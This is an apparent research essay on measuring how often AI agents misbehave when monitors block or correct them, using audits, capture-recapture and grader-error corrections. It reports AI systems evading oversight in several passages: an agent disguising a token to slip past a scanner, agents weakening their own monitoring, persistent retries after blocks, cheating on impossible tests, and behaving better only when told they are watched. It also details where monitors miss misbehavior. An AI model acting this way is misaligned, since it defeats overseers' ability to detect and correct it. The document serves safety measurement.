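In the example with written warnings, a calculation called inverse probability weighting recovers the uncorrected rate of harm from the sessions without a warning. The monitor sent a warning in 90% of 20,000 risky sessions and 5% of 80,000 routine ones. The 2,000 risky sessions without a warning produced 80 harms. Since only one risky session in ten went without a warning, each of these harms counts as ten, for a total of 800. The routine sessions without a warning produced 190 harms, and each counts as slightly more than one, which adds 200. The total is 1,000 harms in 100,000 sessions, which matches the true uncorrected rate of 1%.

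Now suppose that the monitor improves and warns the agent in 99.9% of the risky sessions. Only 20 risky sessions remain without a warning, so each harm among them counts as 1,000. There is a 44% chance that none of the 20 ends in harm, in which case the estimate of the uncorrected rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. With one harm the estimate is 1.2%, and with two it is 2.2%. The method is still unbiased, but a single estimate can be far off. At 100%, no unwarned risky sessions remain to weight, so the method can't estimate the uncorrected rate.

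A more accurate predictor is harder to evaluate. Feng and colleagues, citing Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), warn that violations of overlap become more likely as the algorithm gets more accurate. An inaccurate predictor gives some high-risk patients low scores, so they go untreated, and clinicians who distrust it ignore some of its high scores. Both kinds of mistake leave a few untreated high-risk patients for a statistician to learn from. As the scores improve and clinicians come to follow them, those patients disappear from the data. Feng and colleagues propose randomizing treatment with known probabilities, which can still favor the treatment the algorithm recommends.

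Successful correction also makes the predictor look worse than it is. Lenert and colleagues found that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will seem to degrade. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with an algorithm that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep blood pressure up, so anyone who then compares the warnings with the outcomes will conclude that the algorithm overestimates the risk. A company that judged its agent monitor by how often harm followed a flag would make the same mistake, because if blocking always works, harm never follows a flag and every flag looks like a false alarm.

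### How much a quiet record can rule out

A record with no harm still contains some information. If each session has the same independent chance p of ending in harm, the chance of N sessions without harm is (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so 3/N serves as a 95% upper limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, which it credits to Hanley, to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with some procedure. After 100 operations without a disaster, the risk could still be 3%.

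The limit applies only to the event that somebody counted, under the conditions in which they counted it. One million corrected sessions without a completed harm put the residual rate below about three in a million. To put a limit on the uncorrected rate, the company needs sessions that ran without correction. If it withholds correction from a random share ε of the traffic, there are εN of these, and the limit becomes

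3 / (εN)

| Share without correction | Sessions without correction, out of one million | Upper limit on the uncorrected rate if none ends in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.03% |

With a holdout of 0.1%, a million sessions can't rule out that the model would do harm in 3,000 of them if nobody intervened. Lowering that limit to three in a million would take a billion sessions at the same holdout share. Even these figures are optimistic. If reviewers notice only half of the harms in the holdout, every limit in the table doubles. Sessions that are near-copies of one another also provide less evidence than the same number of distinct sessions.

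In theory, an easier option is to use the attempts that the monitor misses as an accidental holdout, since nobody corrects them. If the monitor misses a share m of attempts and every missed attempt does harm that somebody notices, a record of N quiet sessions limits the attempt rate to 3/(mN). With a miss rate of 20%, one million quiet sessions put the attempt rate below 15 in a million, a far tighter limit than the holdout gave. But a quiet record reveals less about the model when the monitor is better, and with a miss rate of 0.1%, the limit goes back up to 0.3%.

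I would not lean on this route, as the calculation is only as good as m. *(The miss rate has to come from tests on known attempts, and the model's real attempts may be harder to recognize.)*

If a model attempts harm 3,000 times in a million sessions and its monitor misses one attempt in 10,000, there is about a three-in-four chance that none of the attempts succeeds. A model that never attempts harm would also have zero completed harms, so someone who sees only that count has very little basis for telling the two models apart.

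### Bursting

An adaptive controller keeps re-estimating the behavior of the system it controls and adjusts itself to the latest estimate. Some adaptive control systems behave well for long periods, then swing widely without any obvious cause, then settle down again. This well-studied problem is called bursting. Brian Anderson's paper *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) demonstrated it for several widely used estimation algorithms and proposed ways to avoid it.

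During a calm period, the data determine some combinations of the plant's parameters but not others. Small disturbances shift the estimates of the undetermined combinations, and nothing in the data corrects them. In the table of three plants, the estimate could drift from the middle row to either of the others without its predictions becoming less accurate. Control stays good as long as the controller built on the drifting estimate happens to suit the real plant. When it no longer does, the loop becomes unstable and the output swings. The swings provide the data needed to correct the estimate, and another calm period begins.

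Åström's lecture slides, *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduce this to a plant with one unknown parameter and a constant disturbance that the controller's model leaves out. In one case, the true parameter is 1.5, the target output is 1 and the disturbance is 0.9. The system can then rest with its output exactly on target and its estimate of the parameter at 2.4, which is 60% too high. This resting point is stable, but his equations imply that it becomes unstable when the disturbance exceeds about 0.95. Above that level, the output leaves the target in repeated bursts. Someone who watched only the output at rest could not tell how close the system was to becoming unstable.

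It is tempting to read this as a direct warning to anyone who wants to relax an AI safeguard after a few quiet months. I think it supports only part of that warning.*

*The part it does support concerns evidence: good performance under control is compatible with a badly wrong picture of the plant.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. Lack of excitation isn't the only cause of bursting. Espana and Praly (1993) qualify Anderson's explanation, and Åström shows that random variation in a linear system's parameters can also produce bursts. More importantly, bursting requires a controller that keeps adjusting itself based on its own estimates. A safeguard with a fixed threshold doesn't drift this way, however long the system stays quiet. But a team that loosens the threshold a little after every quiet month is doing by hand something close to what the adaptive controller does.

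Failure may also arrive more gradually than in an adaptive loop, which can go from stable to unstable in a small step. If the company relaxes the monitor until it misses one in 1,000 of the model's 3,000 attempts per million sessions, the company should expect three harms in the next million sessions. At one in 100, it should expect 30. It then has a chance to stop well before 3,000, as long as people notice the early harms and can tolerate them. An agent might behave more like the loop if it tries more often once it finds that fewer of its attempts fail. It may also do harm that can't be undone, such as deleting a database or leaking a password, whereas a burst in a factory usually passes.

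One remedy from control engineering does carry over. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) studies an estimator that uses a sliding window of recent data and starts each new estimate from the latest one. In its example, the estimate drifts while the data are uninformative, and large errors appear whenever informative data return. The paper proposes pulling the estimate toward a fixed earlier value instead of the latest one. A company could similarly keep the uncorrected rate from its last holdout or sandbox test until a new test replaces it, instead of lowering it after every month without an incident.

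## How much misbehavior does a monitor miss, and can random audits count it?

Reviewers who read only the flagged sessions can't calculate the monitor's miss rate, because every attempt they find is one the monitor caught. Several calculations so far have used this rate as if it were known.

### Verification bias

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. A scan is cheap and harmless, but confirming cancer requires a biopsy, so doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans look abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the effect with 500 hypothetical patients.

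| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, for an apparent sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 58%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others, so missed cancers were much less likely than caught ones to get into the data.

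The usual correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed in 1983, assumes that patients who had no biopsy resemble biopsied patients with the same scan result. Among biopsied patients, two-thirds of those with abnormal scans had cancer, as did one in eight of those with normal scans. Applying these rates to everyone scanned implies about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and its specificity rises to 91%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the same calculation for three screening tests at once, which would suit a company with several layers of monitoring.

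The correction works if the test result alone determines who gets verified. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that it can fail when doctors also act on other information about the patient. If they biopsied those 40 patients because of worrying symptoms, the other 360 are probably healthier, so the estimate of 50 is probably too high. The same would happen if a company opened unflagged agent sessions only when a user complained. Choosing the sessions at random avoids the problem.

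Even a valid correction can be very imprecise, because it depends on a handful of missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test, with 435 participants, that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

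### A random audit of unflagged sessions

Suppose the company in the running example draws 5,000 of its 97,220 unflagged sessions at random and has people read them closely. Since 200 of the unflagged sessions contain an attempt, the readers should find about 10. Each audited session represents 19.4 unflagged ones, so finding 10 attempts gives an estimate of about 194 missed attempts. The readers could easily find a few more or fewer by chance, so the 95% interval for the estimate runs from 93 to 357.

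Adding the 800 attempts that reviewers confirmed among the 2,780 flags gives an estimated total of 994, with an interval from 893 to 1,157. The attempt rate is therefore estimated at between 0.89% and 1.16%, a range that includes the true value of 1%. The total is fairly precise because most of it comes from a direct count. The miss rate is much less certain, ranging from 10% to 31%.

The company reads 7,780 sessions in total, counting both the flagged sessions and the audit sample. If it had instead drawn that many at random from all 100,000, it would have found about 78 attempts and got a wider interval, from roughly 790 to 1,250. So the monitor is useful for counting as well as for blocking, provided that somebody also samples the sessions it lets through. Tax authorities audit some returns at random for a similar reason.

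These audits don't reduce protection, because the system still blocks every flagged act and people read the unflagged sessions afterwards. That blocking also means the audits can't show what the 800 blocked attempts would have led to. Even if an audit finds no attempts in 5,000 sessions, by the 3/N rule there could still be up to 58 among the 97,220 unflagged sessions.

### Reading some sessions more often than others

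Most sessions in a simple random audit are obviously harmless. A stratified audit divides the sessions into groups and samples some groups more heavily. Suppose the monitor scored 7,220 of the unflagged sessions just below its threshold and the other 90,000 much lower, and 150 of the 200 missed attempts are in the smaller group. The company could audit 2,000 sessions from the smaller group and 3,000 from the larger one. Each session in the smaller group then has a 27.7% chance of being audited, so each attempt found there counts as 3.61 attempts in the estimated total. In the larger group the chance is 3.3%, so each attempt counts as 30.

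The auditors should expect to find about 42 missed attempts in the smaller group and one or two in the larger one. Weighted, these again represent about 200 missed attempts in all. The standard error falls from 61 attempts to 43, and a simple random audit would need about 9,500 sessions to match that. The weights are inverse probabilities, like those that recovered the uncorrected rate in the example with written warnings, but here the company sets the probabilities itself and so knows them exactly.

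Pinterest has run a system like this every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that goes to content violating a given policy. Items with more views or higher risk scores from Pinterest's safety models are more likely to be sampled, and a small constant in the formula gives every item some chance of selection. For three policies, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

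A bad score makes such an estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the score in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3%, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself. Pinterest takes no action against any item because of these labels, so the measurement doesn't affect the system it measures. Its figure describes what users saw with enforcement running, so it corresponds to a residual rate.

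People who want to discover a new kind of misbehavior rather than count it can search even more selectively. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) ranks agents' actions by how much more common they are in one group of runs than in others. On one set of impossible coding tasks, the first confirmed cheat was about the fourth action in this ranking, compared with about the 91st under random sampling. But the ranking doesn't give each action a known chance of being selected, so nobody can estimate a rate of misbehavior from what it finds.

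### When the grader makes mistakes

Pinterest has a language model label its samples, and a company could do the same with agent transcripts. The model will make mistakes, though, so the count needs correcting. If p is the share of sessions with an attempt, then

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the attempts that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

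p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' output. The monitor in the running example has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 98% and a flag rate of 2.78%, so the formula gives the correct misbehavior rate of 1%. The table shows how the estimate changes if the company's figure for specificity is slightly wrong.

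| Assumed specificity | Estimated attempt rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 1.63% |
| 98% | 1.00% |
| 97.5% | 0.36% |
| 97% | below zero |

If the specificity is half a percentage point lower than assumed, the estimate falls by almost two-thirds. An error in the sensitivity matters much less: at 70% instead of 80%, the estimate rises only to 1.15%. Measuring specificity on 1,000 clean sessions would leave an uncertainty of about 0.9 points either way, which allows attempt rates from zero to about 2%. Reducing that uncertainty to a tenth of a point would take about 75,000 clean sessions.

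Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, the corrected count is meaningless unless the specificity is almost perfect. It therefore applies the formula only to reports picked out by an initial search, about 78% of which were real cases. The correction makes little difference when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security holes in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier with a specificity of 94.2%, and the formula moved its estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

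A company can avoid most of this trouble by having people check every flag. That is why the audit calculation added 800 confirmed attempts rather than 2,780 flags. The auditors' finds need the same check. If auditors wrongly report 0.1% of clean sessions, they add about five false finds to the ten real ones, and the estimate of missed attempts rises from 194 to about 290. A second reader can quickly recheck the 15 finds, but rechecking the other 4,985 sessions for attempts the first reader overlooked takes as long as the audit itself.

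The formula also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this happens when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, meaning the grader is hardly better than chance. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case in *Catching One in Five*, from their own company's food-ordering agent. Its automatic gate failed none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate had a sensitivity of zero and raised no false alarms, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

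The model that read those conversations was better than the gate's record suggests. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate never used the notes because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A miss rate therefore has to cover every step from transcript to alert, including the software that selects which findings people see.

### How often monitors are wrong in tests

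Sensitivity and specificity usually come from tests with known answers. For AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues collected 1,505 examples of misbehavior and paired each with a harmless response to a similar or identical request. They tested 22 models as monitors, mostly inexpensive ones and none as strong as today's best. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The wording of the monitor's instructions also affected both rates.

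| Monitor | Instructions | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Give a verdict only | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Quote evidence | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Verdict, with worked examples | 18% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Give a verdict only | 15% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Quote evidence | 7% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict, with worked examples | 11% | 46% |

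These rates are useful for comparing monitors, but a company shouldn't put them into the Rogan-Gladen formula. If 1% of sessions contained an attempt, only about one in 43 flags from a monitor with a 36% false alarm rate would be correct. Many real sessions are much easier to clear than those in the benchmark's harmless half, so the false alarm rate in use could be far lower.

An overall miss rate can also hide large differences between kinds of misbehavior. With verdict-only instructions, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations but 33% of cases in which a model had given in to a misleading hint. Training a monitor on one kind of misbehavior can make it worse at detecting another. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model to spot insecure code, its miss rate for such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for code that games the task's requirements rose from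 49% to 86%.

A monitor may flag many faulty runs without detecting the faults, if it flags clean runs just as often. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserted 200 faults into agents' runs without changing the final reply, then used a model to check the runs. Given only the outcome, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching clean runs equally often, because it received the same text for both. Given each step, the same model flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

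A monitor's measured miss rate also depends on whose misbehavior it is tested on. Some coding agents review their own work before submitting it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions, either in a new conversation or as a follow-up in a conversation that presented the action as the model's own. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

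For code, Khullar and colleagues could run the software tests to see which patches worked. They measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 when the model rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so as a follow-up, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. But in one comparison where the model rated another model's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the follow-up format. A developer who tested the monitor only on a fixed collection of other models' mistakes would have missed the drop.

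Neither telling the model that it had written the patch nor giving it more room to reason made much difference. As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues suggest showing the monitor the action in a new context. Their scenarios were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unclear. A random audit avoids this uncertainty because it measures misses on the deployed model's own sessions, in whatever format the monitor uses.

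Auditors can still fail to recognize misbehavior when they see it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6, a capable model, a case in which an agent looked through a project's version history, where it could find the answer to its coding task. Claude called this "a routine investigation step" and recognized the cheat only after reading a report that described it. An auditor with the same blind spot could read every unflagged session and count none of these cases.

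### Counting with two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two monitors. If the first finds n₁ attempts, the second finds n₂, and they have m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The attempts that the second monitor catches serve as a sample of all attempts. The share of that sample that the first monitor also caught, m/n₂, estimates the first monitor's sensitivity. This method doesn't require knowing either monitor's error rates beforehand or reading unflagged sessions, but people still have to confirm the flags.

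Suppose the first monitor finds 800 of the 1,000 attempts, as before, and a second finds 500. If they miss cases independently, they should have about 400 in common, and the formula gives 1,000. But if they have 450 in common because both tend to catch the same easy cases, the formula gives 889. Together the monitors found 850 attempts, so the formula implies that both missed 39, when they both missed 150.

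*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted version of the formula, along with a standard confidence interval. For the two monitors, this gives a narrow interval of about 872 to 906, which excludes the true total because it accounts for chance but not for overlapping blind spots. The same study lists the method's assumptions: the population is closed, analysts can reliably match cases between the two sources, the sources are independent, and every case has the same chance of appearing in each source. Agent misbehavior badly violates the last assumption, since a deleted database is much easier to notice than a misleading sentence in a report.

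Capture-recapture estimates are more accurate when the monitors work differently. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted known faults into the records of medical agents. A rule-based checker detected 71% of them, a majority vote of language models detected 87%, and the two combined detected 97%. Independent detectors with those rates would have caught about 96% together, which is close to the actual figure, so capture-recapture would have estimated the total number of faults to within a few percent. Combining the two also makes a much better monitor, since together they missed only 3% of the faults, while the language models alone missed 13%.

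But independence on one set of faults doesn't guarantee independence on another. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs of language-model judge on medical notes. Their detection scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when something wrong had been added to a note, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when something important had been left out. Two of these judges could agree closely on the additions, and their results would still be almost useless for estimating the number of omissions. A monitor with the same weakness might miss a failed test that an agent left out of its report.

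*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, so that analysts can check for dependence between any two. A third monitor would help with partly shared weaknesses, but not with cases that all three always miss. For a company that can do some reading, capture-recapture seems most useful as a check: if it gives 889 and a random audit gives 994, the monitors probably share a blind spot.

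### OpenAI's count of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the company had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff had provoked the agent to test it. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers rarer and more serious behavior such as coherent scheming. The monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately.

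This monitor raised no top-severity alerts, so if we take ten million trajectories as a low estimate and treat them as independent, the 3/N rule puts its rate of such alerts below three in ten million. To limit the rate of misbehavior itself, we also need to know how much of it the monitor catches. A competently scheming model would presumably try to misbehave in ways the monitor is likely to miss. If the monitor catches 80% of top-severity cases, there could have been up to about four per ten million trajectories. If it catches 1%, there could have been up to 300, and if it catches none, the record sets no limit, as with the food-ordering gate.

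The true number of misbehavior cases could be higher or lower than the 1,000 moderate alerts, because the alerts include deliberate tests and false alarms but leave out cases the monitor missed. The tests could be the most useful part of the record. Testers know how many attempts they provoked, so the share the monitor caught directly estimates its sensitivity, at least to the kinds of misbehavior people thought of trying.

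The employee reports amount to a small capture-recapture study. The monitor had flagged every one, so m equals n₂ and the formula gives an estimate of zero missed cases. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. A monitor that misses 26% of such cases still has a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten, whereas with 100 reports, a monitor with the same chance of catching them all would miss only 3%. Employees also tend to report behavior conspicuous enough to notice in the middle of other work, which a monitor should find easy to catch too. The match is therefore reassuring about conspicuous misbehavior but is little evidence that the monitor catches subtler cases.

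A random audit would provide much of the missing information. If people read 30,000 of ten million unflagged trajectories and found no misbehavior of moderate severity or worse, the 3/N rule would put the upper limit on missed cases at about 1,000, the same order of magnitude as the number of alerts. Reading more of the trajectories that scored just below the alert threshold would help find cases the monitor narrowly missed. But even an audit of this size is far too small for failures as rare as those in the top category should be, so other methods are needed for them.

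An audit also can't sample sessions that the company doesn't record. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) investigated how much of OpenAI's agent traffic was monitored as of July 2026. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of the traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but only an estimated 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that reached its stronger models through another internal route. If the uncovered sessions were like the covered ones, dividing the audit's count by the fraction covered would correct for the gap. But they may differ, because agents can create gaps themselves. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes agents that weakened the monitoring while they worked, and a gap made by an agent is more likely than a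 random one to contain misbehavior.

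## Does being corrected change what the system does next?

The calculations so far have assumed that blocking an attempt doesn't affect what the model does next. In the running example, each session contains at most one attempt, and the safeguards don't affect whether the model makes it. But real agents read the refusal and keep working. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a setup in which a language model allows or blocks each command that a coding agent wants to run. When it blocks one, the agent's next input contains the reason in place of the command's output, along with an instruction to choose a safer alternative and not to retry the same operation in another form.

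If correcting one action or session affects later actions or other sessions, statisticians call the effect carryover. Drug trials have the same problem if each patient takes two drugs in turn and the first is still in the blood when the second begins.

### Stopping, asking and trying again

*AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, lets developers instruct a blocked agent to ask the user for permission, suggest a way around the restricted resource, or retry until the system grants access automatically.

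Without such instructions, agents respond to a denied action in different ways. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under security restrictions that the agents learned about only by running into them. Some agents retried the denied action, some found another route and some gave up. The extra failures under the strictest policy came mostly from runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, rather than from runs that stopped early. Because the tasks and restrictions were ordinary, a retry was not necessarily misbehavior, but every retry would still appear in a log of denials.

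The wording of a refusal also affects the number of blocked calls. In tests of the guardrail in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 per action. When the guardrail gave feedback with its refusals, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions, or about 1.4 per action. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model under attack. Among cases with a denial, 56% had at least two denials when the agent got a full explanation, compared with 70% when it got a generic message and 77% when it got no message. A company that started explaining its refusals could see blocked calls fall by almost half and mistake this for an improvement in the model.

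If the agent in the running example retries each of the 800 blocked attempts once, the log holds 1,800 attempts instead of 1,000. If the monitor also catches 80% of the retries, 160 get through. The table adds an agent that never gives up, and assumes that every attempt the monitor misses succeeds and that the agent then stops.

| After a block, the agent | Attempts | Sessions with an attempt | Sessions with a completed harm |
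|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Tries once more | 1,800 | 1,000 | 360 |
| Keeps trying until one gets through | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The monitor misses 20% of attempts in every case, but it prevents 80% of the harm if the agent stops, 64% if the agent tries once more, and none if the agent keeps trying. Working back from the residual rate also gives a wrong estimate of how many sessions contain an attempt. With one retry, dividing the residual rate of 0.36% by the 20% miss rate gives 1.8%, but the true figure is 1%.

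Correction can also reduce the number of attempts in the log. Suppose the model would make three attempts in each of the 1,000 bad sessions if left alone, but the system ends a session at the first attempt it catches. The model then makes a second attempt in only one fifth of these sessions and a third attempt in one twenty-fifth, so the log shows about 1,240 attempts instead of 3,000.

### Counting first attempts

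The first attempt in a session is a cleaner unit, because the agent can't yet be reacting to a block in that session. All the agents just described make exactly 1,000 first attempts, however many follow.

False alarms can slightly raise the attempt rate. The example's monitor also flags 1,980 clean sessions, and the system refuses something harmless in each. If one in 20 of those refusals provokes the agent into a forbidden workaround, 99 more sessions contain an attempt, and the rate rises from 1% to about 1.1%. An analyst can avoid this by counting only attempts that come before any correction and censoring wrongly flagged sessions, which means treating them as if they ended at the false alarm. This works if false alarms occur at random, but monitors tend to raise them during risky work, so the analyst should compare sessions with similar work.

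Whether one counts runs or actions makes a large difference in real incidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. These occurred in only 10 runs, so the rate is either 8% of runs or about 16 actions per 100 runs. Seventeen of the actions came from one model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), that model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off.

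The drawback of counting first attempts is that it ignores persistence, which decides whether a blocked attempt eventually becomes a harm.

### OpenAI's long-running model

An internal OpenAI model that had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry also got around its sandbox. The main problem was its persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox got in their way, but this one often kept trying. Although OpenAI had tested it before giving staff limited access, the existing evaluations missed the behavior.

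In the GitHub episode, OpenAI told the model to post only to Slack, but under the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, participants are asked to post to GitHub. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub post when they couldn't get out of the sandbox. If they also began by trying to post, counting first attempts would not distinguish them from the new model.

In the episode with the blocked login token, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that graded submissions. Its reasoning and its comments to the user stated that it was disguising the token to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI concluded that monitors need to read the whole trajectory.

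Without correction, there would be no scanner to get past, so the model's rate of circumvention would be zero even if it often took private solutions. Anyone estimating an uncorrected rate should therefore count the underlying act, here taking private solutions, and report circumvention separately.

During the pause, OpenAI added training on retaining instructions to address a weakness it had found in long sessions. The new monitor alerts the user when it pauses a session, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

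OpenAI's replay covered only a small set of environments, all chosen because the model had misbehaved there. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company also warns that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehavior, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect.

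That warning matters more because of how OpenAI chose the environments. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of its runs in some environment, and a developer selects that environment because the one recorded run went wrong. Replays will show misbehavior about 30% of the time even if nothing has changed, so a fall from 100% to 30% would not be evidence of improvement. The share of misaligned actions that the monitor catches is a better measure, since it counts only actions that occurred. But it applies to failures like those already found and doesn't give a rate for ordinary work.

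The quiet weeks after OpenAI restored access have a similar weakness as evidence. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt less often, so the record covers several versions of the safeguards.

### Behavior that depends on being watched

A model can also react to a correction that hasn't happened yet, if it expects one. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing or watching it, whether or not this changes what it does. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, compare its influence to the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is studying them. The researchers located activity inside several open models that corresponds to this awareness. Turning that activity up or down changed safety behavior, but not in the same way in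 every model.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as the rate of a behavior under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If recognizing the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. They also prove that an average over both conditions can't reveal the gap. A model that misbehaves half the time in both conditions has the same average as one that always misbehaves in one condition and never in the other.

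Oversight can influence a model that hasn't decided whether it is in a test. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The term applies even if the model is wrong about how the oversight works, and whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. In one scenario, a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered whether anyone would know if it did, and concluded that its use of code would be visible and that it had better comply.

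One study examined a stage in the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, that was meant to improve its capabilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI wasn't training it on alignment tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on capability tests. Metagaming did not reliably make the model behave better. In a test about falsifying survey answers, reasoning about oversight became more common, but the misbehavior rate ended up close to where it began.

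In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of that stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. That figure includes only what the model wrote and the detector flagged, so it has the same limits as any other flag rate.

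If a model's good behavior depends on believing it is monitored, that behavior will last only where the model believes this. OpenAI warns that turning caught incidents into evaluations and then improving the model's scores on them may keep selecting for this dependence. Four months later, the company built evaluations from the long-running model's incidents and reported that improvement on them led to safer behavior in use. Both statements can be true, because the company was also monitoring the model in use.

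### What a change of instruction can isolate

The simplest way to study how being watched affects a model is to change what the model is told about being watched. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 coding tasks with different sentences added to its standing instructions. No correct solution can pass the tests for these tasks, so every pass is a cheat.

| Content of the added sentence | Cheats on 60 tasks |
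|---|---|
| No sentence added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

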